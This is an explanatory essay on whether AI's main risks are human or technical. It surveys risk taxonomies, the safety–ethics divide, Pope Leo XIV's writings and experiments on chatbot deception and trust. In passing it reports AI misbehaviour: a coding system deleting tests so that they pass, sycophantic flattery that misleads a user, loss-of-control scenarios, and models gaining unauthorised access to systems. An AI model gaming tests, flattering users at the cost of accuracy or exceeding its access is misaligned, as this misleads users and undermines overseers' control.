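# Are the main risks of AI human or technical?

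## How AI risks are sorted into human and technical

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, for example to recognise faces, translate between languages, steer cars or hold a conversation. Researchers disagree about which of its dangers matter most. Some writers think the gravest dangers are AI's effects on people and their relationships, including how they talk, what they create and who they take themselves to be. Defenders of this human-risk claim apply it even to systems that work exactly as designed. Others give priority to technical failure, especially the possibility that capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended.

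Both sides rely on a small set of terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | An AI system behaves in a way its developers did not intend, through error, fragility or misalignment | A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits a cyclist |
| Misalignment | The goals a system acts on differ from those its developers or users intended | A coding system told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests |
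| Misuse | People deliberately use an AI system to do harm | A fraudster imitates a daughter's voice to get money out of her father |
| Structural risk | AI changes incentives and institutions in a way that leads to harm, with no single malfunction or culprit | Better tracking of submarines tempts a nuclear state to strike first in a crisis |
| Social harm | The use of AI damages people, relationships, culture or institutions, whether or not the system works as designed | Pupils who hand every essay to a chatbot never learn to argue on paper |
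| Existential risk | Humanity may die out, or lose its prospects drastically and for good | A system more capable than any human institution escapes control and nobody can regain it |

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a risk, so several can apply to the same event. "Technical failure", "misuse" and "structural risk" describe how harm comes about, "social harm" describes what is harmed, and "existential risk" describes how much is at stake.

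Much of the recent argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called "weights". Developers feed it an enormous quantity of text and have it repeatedly guess the next word or fragment of a word. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct word would have received a higher probability. (Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct continuation.) The resulting network can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, then ask people to compare pairs of outputs, and adjust the weights until the model produces more of what the raters preferred. Harding and Kirk-Giannini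 (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that this method is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. Engineers do not write the model's final behaviour line by line, and its weights partly reflect the raters' tastes.

### Four questions in one

A "technical" risk can mean one caused by a machine's behaviour, one that damages bodies, property or infrastructure rather than friendships or habits of thought, or one that engineers could fix. In much public argument, the word means little more than that the risk would come with very powerful future systems. "Human" has four matching senses. Knowing a harm's cause doesn't settle what it damages, what would remedy it or when it would come. A risk can therefore be technical in one sense and human in another, so two categories are too few to distinguish the possible cases.

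In an invented case, Daniel wrongly suspects that his brother has been taking money from their mother's account. He describes his suspicion to a chatbot whose developers have tuned it to please its users. The chatbot tells him that his concerns are well founded, finds a pattern in the withdrawals and helps him draft a letter of accusation, after which the brothers stop speaking.

An engineer would point to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, which can result from the human ratings used to train it. This is a technical failure because the developers wanted a chatbot that was both pleasant and accurate, and got one that was only pleasant. But people gave those ratings, a company decided how much weight they should carry, and Daniel already had the suspicion when he started the conversation. If the company wanted the chatbot to agree with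 users because it knew this kept customers coming back, then the same conversation would involve no technical failure, since the system worked as designed.

The damage is to Daniel's grasp of the facts and to a family, so by that test the harm is plainly human. The remedies can be technical or human. The developers could retrain the model to contradict people who are wrong, a regulator could make firms answer for advice of this kind, and Daniel could have asked his mother. The best remedy depends on cost and effectiveness, and the origin of the fault is a poor guide to either. As for timing, the quarrel happens now, with a product already on the market, but the tendency behind it entered the model during training. Anyone who classifies the case as human because of the estrangement may overlook fixing the model, which could be the cheapest remedy.

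### Three published classifications

By 2019, analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. "Accident" meant harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is roughly what "technical failure" means here. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the tool or the system that misbehaved. They compared AI with the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which contributed to the war's outbreak and scope. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, to cover such cases.

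They distinguished the categories by asking whose behaviour would have to change. For misuse, the focus is on a malicious individual's motives or access, and for accidents, on an engineer's patience and competence. A structural risk would stay roughly the same if any one agent behaved differently. Their examples of structural risks include monopolistic markets, job displacement, the erosion of privacy, and the fear that AI could expose a state's nuclear forces and so push even a defensively minded government to escalate early.

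Structure can also produce what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed brittle vision software. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, so better vision software alone would not have saved the victim. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The case is good evidence for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main point, that a correct description of the final malfunction can leave out most of the explanation.

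It also shows that their categories overlap, since the crash was an accident with structural causes. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that if "structural" means only that structural causes are especially important, the category has vague boundaries. Blame also makes the categories hard to apply. Commenters on a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued over whether a catastrophe caused by negligence is an accident. The AI researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "accident" does carry blame when applied to a product, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. So a company might have good reason to prefer "structural" to "accident".

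The scheme has a larger gap for the human-risk claim. Its structural examples concern states, markets and firms under competitive pressure. But a person might slowly stop trusting her own judgement because a chatbot always has an answer ready. Neither malice nor malfunction would have caused this, and it would be hard to identify a rivalry that did.

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a database they built around a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The first version, of August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). One of the database's two classifications, the causal taxonomy, sorts risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether it occurs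 before or after developers deploy the system. Slattery and colleagues found enough detail to code 1,480 entries this way.

| What the taxonomy records | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38%, interaction of the two or unclear 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unspecified about 30% (by subtraction) |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unspecified 25% |

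The percentages count the entries that framework compilers thought worth listing, so the near tie between machines and people does not show that the two kinds of risk are equally great. A minor nuisance and a possible catastrophe each count as one entry, and the database does not record how likely or severe any risk is.

The taxonomy's main merit is that it classifies causes separately from effects, which it sorts into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists overreliance on AI, loss of human agency and the cultural devaluation of human effort alongside systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Someone worried about creativity or dependence can find the relevant entries without first deciding whether a person or a machine is to blame. The same exercise also shows how partial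 any single list is, since the average framework touched on only eight of the 24 subdomains.

The classification handles chains of causes less well, because it assigns each risk exactly one entity. In Daniel's case, it is not obvious which entity that should be. A machine gave the bad advice, but people chose what to reward when training it, and a coder might reasonably put the case among the 21% that are interactive or unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, but they suggest that regulators might address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. This assumes that the remedy lies wherever the cause does. More training might have helped the engineers at Uber, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced their decision to pressure from the market and from their superiors.

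Governments stand behind the third scheme. After a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 they set up the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the science, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with the guidance of more than 100 experts. They use three categories. Malicious use takes in AI-generated content for crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are either failures of reliability or loss of control. Systemic risks, which result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, comprise effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

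Technical risks include current problems as well as possible future ones. Bengio and colleagues classify as malfunctions both the invented facts and faulty code that users already encounter and scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause such a loss of control. They place risks to human autonomy under a separate heading, because these risks can arise without a malfunction or malicious intent.

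However, the border between malfunctions and systemic risks depends partly on scale. A chatbot that misleads one person like Daniel has a reliability problem. If a hundred million people take their suspicions to chatbots like it, the same behaviour threatens autonomy across a society. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. Of its eight risk topics, only autonomy is mainly about how ordinary, well-meant use affects people's minds, and none is devoted to culture or creative work. This selection reflects the report's remit, which was to complement broader assessments such as that of a United Nations panel, and doesn't imply that the omitted harms are small.

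### What counts as "AI safety"

Most people who work on these risks belong to one of two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk from machines more intelligent than people. Its technical agenda includes keeping systems robust in unfamiliar conditions and supervising systems that people can no longer easily check. The ethics community draws on critical theory and the social study of technology, and it concentrates on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an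 existing inequity that the system has learned and amplified.

Neither community deals only with human risks or only with technical ones. Bias in a training set concerns engineers as well as ethicists, and safety researchers write about regulation. But the name "AI safety" influences funding and whom politicians consult, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini think its meaning is worth fighting over. They defend a broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would say they already accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often uses a narrower one in practice. This is either the Catastrophic Conception, which confines AI safety mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, or the Engineering Conception,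 which admits only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against confining AI safety to catastrophe. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its central topics, such as how to interpret a model's inner workings or make it withstand attack, are not specific to catastrophe. The harms also share causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. They also object on practical grounds that a field restricted to catastrophe will automatically give other harm-reducing work lower priority, whatever its merits. It also favours researchers who already accept the focus on catastrophe. If two teams ran similar experiments on a present-day model, only the team willing to promise lessons for future systems would count as doing safety research. They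 add that developers could talk about safety from distant risks while resisting effective rules in the present.

One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm better than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not. This reply is sound as a point about definitions but weaker as a prediction, because they describe the broad field as one that ranks projects by their expected reduction of harm, and a field that really did so would almost inevitably do well by that measure. Real funders would have to compare harms they can count today with disasters that have never happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work is much easier to assess on existing systems, which gives present harms an advantage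 unrelated to their importance.

Even the broad definition has a limit that matters for the human-risk claim. On their account, safety research assumes that an outcome is harmful and that someone could measure whether it has occurred. A cyberattack clearly meets both conditions. But if people begin to write alike, or to confide in software before they confide in friends, someone must first show that this is harmful.

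## The claim that the main risks are human

In a message dated 24 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV called the challenge of AI "not technological, but anthropological". He meant that it concerns what human beings are and how they live together, more than how well machines work. Writers who don't rely on religion have reached similar views, and some go further by dismissing fears of technical catastrophe.

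### Leo XIV's message of January 2026

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, Leo XIV starts from the idea that each person has a unique face and voice, by which others recognize her. He notes that the Greek word for "person" referred to the face, and he derives the Latin word from a verb meaning "to sound through". Linguists doubt the Latin derivation, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also considers faces and voices sacred, because he believes that God made human beings in order to converse with them and that each person's calling emerges through her relationships with others.

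AI systems can now simulate faces and voices, and Leo argues that they also simulate wisdom, responsibility, empathy and friendship. A forged video of a politician misinforms the public, but he thinks a chatbot that sounds like a friend has a deeper effect because it enters human relationships. Chatbots are always available and excessively affectionate, he writes, so they can shape users' moods without their noticing. He expects society to suffer as well, because we learn by having to get on with friends who differ from us. Someone who instead confides in a system that catalogues her thoughts ends up in "a world of mirrors".

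Leo thinks social media have already weakened people's ability to listen and think critically, because algorithms that maximise engagement reward quick emotion over slower efforts to understand. He thinks naive trust in AI as an all-knowing friend makes this worse. He accepts that AI can help with tasks, but he expects people who keep relying on it to avoid the effort of thinking to lose cognitive, emotional and communication skills. In the arts, he fears that machines will turn people into "passive consumers of unthought thoughts". The message's only footnote is to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian, so evidence for these predictions has to come from elsewhere.

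None of this requires AI to malfunction. Leo does discuss bias and inaccuracy, which can both be technical failures, but he presents inaccuracy as worsening an existing problem. He never mentions misalignment, so readers can only infer how he would rank it against the dangers he lists.

The phrase "not technological" seems to rank human risks above technical ones, as does Leo's remark that the real question is what people will be able to achieve, not what machines will. But he also asks developers to be open about how they design and moderate their models, legislators to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, media companies to label AI-generated content, and schools to teach pupils how AI works. Several of these remedies would change the technology. His phrase therefore makes more sense as a claim about what AI puts at stake than as a claim about what causes the risks or how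 to reduce them. A reader could agree that humanity is at stake and still think that a misaligned system is the most likely thing to destroy it.

Leo repeated the phrase on 22 May, in a speech that the Vatican published as *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (2026). He tied it closely to doctrine, saying that people are losing their sense of what it means to be human and can recover it only by contemplating Christ. A reader who doesn't share his faith can accept much of this diagnosis but needs other grounds for it.

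### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican released the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) three days after the speech. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching and carries more authority than a yearly message. Leo had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII confronted industrial capitalism. Much of the new letter concerns Catholic social doctrine, work and war. The core of its argument about AI is in paragraphs 98 to 112.

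Leo begins with how little developers know about their own systems. He says they "cultivate" a system more than they "build" it, because they create a framework in which the intelligence grows rather than designing every detail. Safety researchers often start from the same fact and reason that if nobody wrote down a system's goals, nobody can be sure what they are. Leo instead calls for scientific research together with moral and spiritual discernment, and then asks what kind of thing AI is.

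His answer is in paragraph 99, which *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, in the religious magazine First Things, quotes in full. He writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence and often surpass people in speed and computing power. But they have no body, experiences or conscience, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love, work or friendship mean. Their learning is a statistical adjustment to data, unlike the growth of a person who has made mistakes, been forgiven and kept promises.

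Leo is milder on personal use than he was in January. He writes in paragraph 100 that imitated advice, empathy and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful", but he worries that users will mistake the imitation for a relationship. This matters for the human-risk claim because it places much of the danger in the user's misunderstanding. A widower might gain from practising difficult conversations with a chatbot before ringing his son. But if he stops ringing his son because the chatbot is easier company, he has made the mistake Leo worries about.

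The encyclical also denies that AI is neutral. Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, a sympathetic essay by a law scholar, explains that developers build their choices and priorities into the design. Leo wants people to ask what picture of the human person the data and the model contain. He adds that software makes a decision look objective, which lets the people responsible for it disown it. For example, a housing officer who turns a family away can blame the software's score. Leo also objects that such a system cannot show mercy or act on the hope that people can change. But the same is true of any rigid written rule, and such a rule sometimes protects an applicant from an official who dislikes him.

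Leo challenges the technical account most directly when he discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He thinks this "moralization of machines" is not enough unless the public can discuss those values and hold them to shared standards. Otherwise, he thinks, the few companies that control AI will impose their own moral vision on everyone else. He wants communities to have time to take part and ask questions, even if this sometimes slows the adoption of AI.

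This is a good argument against treating alignment as the whole solution. If every chatbot followed one firm's moral code perfectly, the firm would have enormous influence that nobody had voted to give it. But the argument is about whose values a system should act on, and it assumes that alignment works. Technical safety researchers worry that developers may be unable to give a system anybody's values reliably, even if a society has agreed through public debate on which values to use.

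Leo traces these particular complaints to what he, following his predecessor Francis, calls the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. He argues that AI amplifies this paradigm and threatens to normalize an anti-human vision in which a full life means having more, removing weakness and controlling everything. Su explains that Leo's call to "disarm" AI means giving up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. Leo considers this danger deeper than any misuse of a particular tool, but that comparison doesn't cover a system that acts against its developers' intentions.

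### Secular versions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued much of this fifty years earlier. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was more disturbed that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a step towards automatic therapy. He concluded that people ought not, on moral grounds, to give computers certain tasks, especially those that call for respect, understanding and love, however capable computers become.

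The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a prominent atheist, agreed with Leo about the danger of simulated persons. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023) he compared them to forged banknotes. Money works because people can trust it, and conversation and democracy similarly depend on people knowing that they are dealing with a real person. People instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, which makes them easy to exploit. Dennett wanted AI companies to watermark their output, as governments protect banknotes, and he wanted severe criminal penalties for passing off fake people as real. Leo's message does not rank the dangers, but Dennett called counterfeit people the most dangerous artefacts in human history.

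Also in 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *The Economist* that AI had gained the key to human civilisation by mastering language. Money, laws and religions exist because people tell and believe stories about them. A system that can tell such stories and win people's affection could therefore change a culture without being conscious or having a body. Harari gives AI a more active role than Leo does, imagining systems that create their own culture, which brings him closer to people who fear that machines will escape human control.

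In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, Eisikovits (2023) is mainly concerned with small daily judgements. Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People decide every day whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. He argues that they will get worse at making these decisions as they leave more of them to algorithms. Recommendation systems also leave less room for the chance discoveries that people later value, and ChatGPT threatens the writing assignments through which students learn to think.

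The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who worked at Google as an AI ethicist before moving to the University of Edinburgh, thinks the danger lies in how people see themselves. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that a language model reflects human intelligence without having any, just as a mirror shows a face without containing one. She told Nautilus that believing AI is intelligent does harm, because people who think of their own minds as machines lose confidence in human judgement and defer to software. Vallor thinks societies need that confidence to deal with the climate emergency and the weakening of democracy, and that "everything in the AI world is working against that".

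Vallor's argument depends partly on a disputed view of what language models are. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made such models possible, thinks they understand language much as people do. Vallor replies that a model's "concepts" are statistical associations and that thinking requires experience. But much of her warning would still hold if Hinton were right. People could still lose the habit of judging for themselves, perhaps faster, if they deferred to a machine that understood them.

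All of these writers think that an imitation can change people who treat it as the real thing or let it do their work, and none of them appeals to God to explain why. Beyond that, they agree less than a list of their names suggests. Dennett worries mainly about people who make or use counterfeits, which is close to misuse. Eisikovits describes ordinary customers using ordinary products, without any deception. Weizenbaum and Vallor fear a mistaken idea of the human mind, which engineers can hold as easily as customers.

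### The argument restated

A version that Leo and most of the secular writers could accept would run as follows.

1. People develop and keep their abilities, and their sense of who they are, partly by dealing with other people and by making their own efforts to think, judge and create.
2. AI systems can imitate both the company of other people and the results of those efforts.
3. Many people will choose the imitation, because it is cheap, pleasant and always available, and because companies profit from supplying it.
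4. The more they choose it, the less they practise the originals, and the weaker their relationships, judgement and creativity become.
5. This loss is a serious harm, even when the people concerned are content with the exchange.
6. Making AI systems do exactly what their developers and users intend would not prevent it.

The first four premises describe how people behave and develop, so experiments can test at least parts of them. Choosing the imitation does not necessarily weaken people. A shy person might rehearse with a chatbot and then talk to more people than before, in which case the fourth premise would be false for her.

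The fifth is a value judgement, and history gives some reason to doubt it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates relates an old complaint that writing would weaken people's memories. It probably did, but few people would give up writing to get their memories back. A defender of the argument has to show that judgement and friendship are unlike memory, so that no benefit could make up for losing them. Leo can say that God gave people these gifts so that they might grow. Eisikovits appeals instead to what people consider essential to being human, which works less well if their opinion changes along with their habits.

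In the sixth premise, "perfect engineering" means that a system does what its makers and users want, and in that sense the premise is convincing. Suppose Amina, who is sixteen, asks for an essay on the causes of the French Revolution. A perfectly obedient system writes an excellent one, and she learns very little. A company could instead design a tutor that asks her questions and makes her write the essay herself, so engineering can reduce the harm. But the company would have to want to do that, and Amina would have to keep using the tutor while her classmates' chatbots wrote their essays for them. Better control of the model would not remove this obstacle, because the obstacle is what people want from the product.

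If the premises hold, they show that these harms are serious and would persist even if AI systems were perfectly engineered. To show that these harms are also a greater risk than technical failure, the argument needs a further premise, that technical failure threatens less harm overall, given how likely, severe and lasting each kind of harm would be.

Eisikovits tries to supply this premise by arguing that catastrophe is very unlikely. He calls fears of AI disaster "overblown and misdirected" and says that the technology is "nowhere near" able to do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. He reasoned that existing systems carried out specific tasks, could not plan a chain of goals and lacked independent access to critical infrastructure. These reasons were reasonable in 2023 but are weaker now. Developers sell agents that plan and act over many steps, and in July 2026 Anthropic,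 which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents did not come close to ending civilisation, but nobody can now dismiss technical catastrophe merely by saying that AI systems don't do such things.

Vallor and Su suggest another argument, that people need sound judgement to deal with every other danger, so losing it might matter more than any of them. Su cites the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that people form virtues such as prudence and courage by repeated action, from which it follows that they can lose them through disuse. She calls whether people will keep the faculties they need to judge AI at all a prior question. This is a strong reason to act early, but it only weakly supports ranking the human harms higher. If poor judgement is dangerous because it leaves people unable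 to stop a technical catastrophe, part of the argument's force comes from the severity of that catastrophe.

Leo's religion could supply the missing premise more directly. In his May speech he said the Church's primary concern is the eternal salvation of every person, and someone who believes this may reasonably think there are worse things than dying. Eisikovits's argument has no such religious basis. He accepts that the human species "will survive such losses" and that its existence will be poorer for them. Since most people would prefer a poorer existence to extinction, his ranking depends on extinction being very improbable.

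### The dispute over the encyclical

*Magnifica Humanitas* disappointed many readers who take that possibility seriously. *What the Pope got wrong*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, praised the encyclical's criticism of the race for more powerful algorithms and its advice on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But it complained that the encyclical read at times like an AI ethics paper from 2022, concerned with biased algorithms, water use and control over data. Leo does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. The omission also weakens what he writes about present concerns. He offers retraining as a remedy for unemployment, which might help workers from one declining industry but would do little if AI could do most jobs.

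Su reports a related criticism from the political writer Yuval Levin, who thinks Leo defines AI by what it lacks, a definition too narrow to account for how much AI could change the world. This seems right about paragraph 99. Leo can reasonably say that a machine has no inner life, but that doesn't mean its powers are modest. A chess program can beat grandmasters without knowing from within what winning means. A system that pursued the wrong goal could also do harm without an inner life.

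Transformer also argued that the Vatican had done better sixteen months earlier, when two of its departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. The note appeared on 28 January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, according to *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, a report from the American bishops' conference (USCCB). According to Transformer, the note discussed both AGI and catastrophic risk, so it looks like a step back that the encyclical, which has greater authority, discusses neither.

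The contrast is real but not as sharp as Transformer suggests. In the note, the Vatican described AGI and the hope that it might lead to a superintelligence beyond human intellect. It also acknowledged the fear that such developments, "even if hypothetical", could one day eclipse the human person. But it then objected that people on all sides of that debate wrongly use the word "intelligence" in the same sense for humans and machines. In *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) took the note's first lesson to be that AI is a tool that performs tasks and does not think. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the Vatican warned that people may make AI a substitute for God and so enslave themselves to their own work. The danger in that passage is idolatry, which does not require the machine to have goals. The Vatican was readier in the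 note than Leo to name the technical fears, but its account of AI was already much like his.

At the encyclical's launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah supported Leo's approach but questioned part of his account of AI (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing right, so the world needs critics who are not under those pressures. He rejected the idea that computer scientists are the best people to settle questions about AI. He argued that science can explain how a model works, but that what character it should have is more clearly a question for religion, philosophy and society at large.

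Olah asked the Church for help with the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of the models themselves. He said that if AI displaces labour on a very large scale, no mechanism yet exists for sharing the gains between countries. He leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models, and he reported finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, though he said he did not know what this meant. A state can play the role of fear in a system's behaviour without anyone feeling afraid, so the finding doesn't refute Leo, but it does make his flat denial in paragraph 99 look premature. Olah didn't raise loss of control or extinction either, although his company was founded by people who worry about both. Someone who heard only the launch could have concluded that the industry and the Pope broadly agreed on what to worry about.

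Some Catholics thought that Leo was too gentle about the human risks. The First Things essay welcomes paragraph 99 but calls the remark about helpful imitations "incredibly damaging". It argues that companies have deliberately designed flattering chatbots and drawn millions of people into relationships that led to emotional dependence, psychosis and suicide, though it gives no source for the figure of millions. The essay shows that the human-risk claim can lead to a much harsher verdict on chatbots than Leo's. It also considers his concern with data centres and badly paid data labellers outdated, for reasons unrelated to AGI.

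In a comment on the Transformer article, a reader defending Leo replied that nobody knows whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and that warnings many people find exaggerated could do more harm than good. The argument has some merit for a pope, because encyclicals are meant to last for generations and he would look foolish if a forecast failed within five years. But Leo could have discussed catastrophe as a possibility without forecasting it, as the 2025 note did with AGI.

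Leo's defenders can find better evidence in what he asks governments and companies to do. In the encyclical, he calls for an international framework to curb the technological arms race, for rigorous evaluation and sometimes slower adoption of AI, and for people to keep machines from making lethal decisions. Many who fear a technical catastrophe want similar things. They would also demand that no company release a frontier model before independent experts have tested it, a demand that another reader of the Transformer article found missing from the encyclical. Slower adoption gives schools and families time to adjust, but it does little about a system that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

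## Effects on communication

Dennett feared that people would no longer know whether they were talking to a person, and Harari feared that machines would use their command of language to change what people believe. Others worry that people who consult the same few chatbots will start to sound like them. Researchers have tested parts of all three predictions, mostly in short experiments with paid volunteers. Short experiments can't provide enough evidence for the larger claims about public life that each prediction involves.

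### Mistaking machines for people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Interrogators held both conversations at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the partner they thought was human. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

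In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. But Jones and Bergen had told both models to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When they left out this persona and told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama, and the students in particular usually spotted the machine. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which they included to check that interrogators weren't simply guessing, scored 23%. A model can therefore pass for a stranger in a short chat if someone sets it up to do so, but this doesn't show that ordinary chatbots fool people by default.

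Most interrogators relied on small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They did better when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. People who often used chatbots were not consistently better at the task.

People who work together by text seem barely able to tell AI teammates from human ones. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants collaborated in groups of three, some of which included AI agents. They labelled 32% of their AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of their human teammates.

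Even someone who never meets a disguised chatbot may have to wonder who wrote a friend's message. An apology means something partly because it takes thought and effort to write. If Priya learns that a chatbot wrote her colleague's apology for missing her leaving party, she knows less about whether he is sorry. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes messages with an AI label as less "diagnostic" of the sender's moral character, meaning that readers can infer less about it from them.

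Readers often penalise writers for using AI, even when they only believe it was used. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although people had written every profile. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 further experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure lowered trust. Heavier use seems to increase the penalty. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers' comments became harsher as the disclosed share of AI writing rose, and many readers attributed extensive use to laziness. However, Li and Yang found in 2024 that an AI label made no significant difference to how accurate or credible readers thought a text was.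 Perhaps the label matters less for factual claims because readers can check them elsewhere, while they have to trust the sender about feelings such as remorse.

In ordinary life, few senders disclose that they used AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email and to rate its sender. They told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could have been either. They told the rest nothing. A reader who weighed the possibilities would form the impression

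*I* = *p* × *I*(AI) + (1 − *p*) × *I*(human),

where *p* is the probability that AI wrote the message, and *I*(AI) and *I*(human) are the impressions she would form if she knew. Someone who thought AI wrote a third of such emails should therefore mark the sender down by a third of the full penalty.

Participants judged senders much more harshly when they knew that AI had written the message. But participants who heard nothing about AI rated senders almost exactly as if the senders had written every word, and those reminded that AI might be involved still formed impressions that were too favourable. Many participants already knew of the practice, since 46% had used such tools to write messages in the previous two weeks.

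This result complicates Dennett's comparison with forged banknotes. Forgery ruins a currency when people start refusing notes, but Zhu and Molnar's participants still accepted all the messages they read. That leaves them open to deception, but it is not yet the collapse of trust that Dennett had in mind. To support his larger claim, researchers would have to show that suspicion grows over time and that people act on it, for example by ignoring sincere letters or giving up on political discussion online. They would also have to study more than brief exchanges between strangers, because old friends can phone each other to check, although cloned voices make that less reliable.

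Research on crisis counselling hints at how suspicion might affect communication. *Are you an AI?* (2026) found that counsellors who acknowledged clients' doubts about AI and reassured them had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. This is a correlation, and clients who were already doing well may have been easier to reassure.

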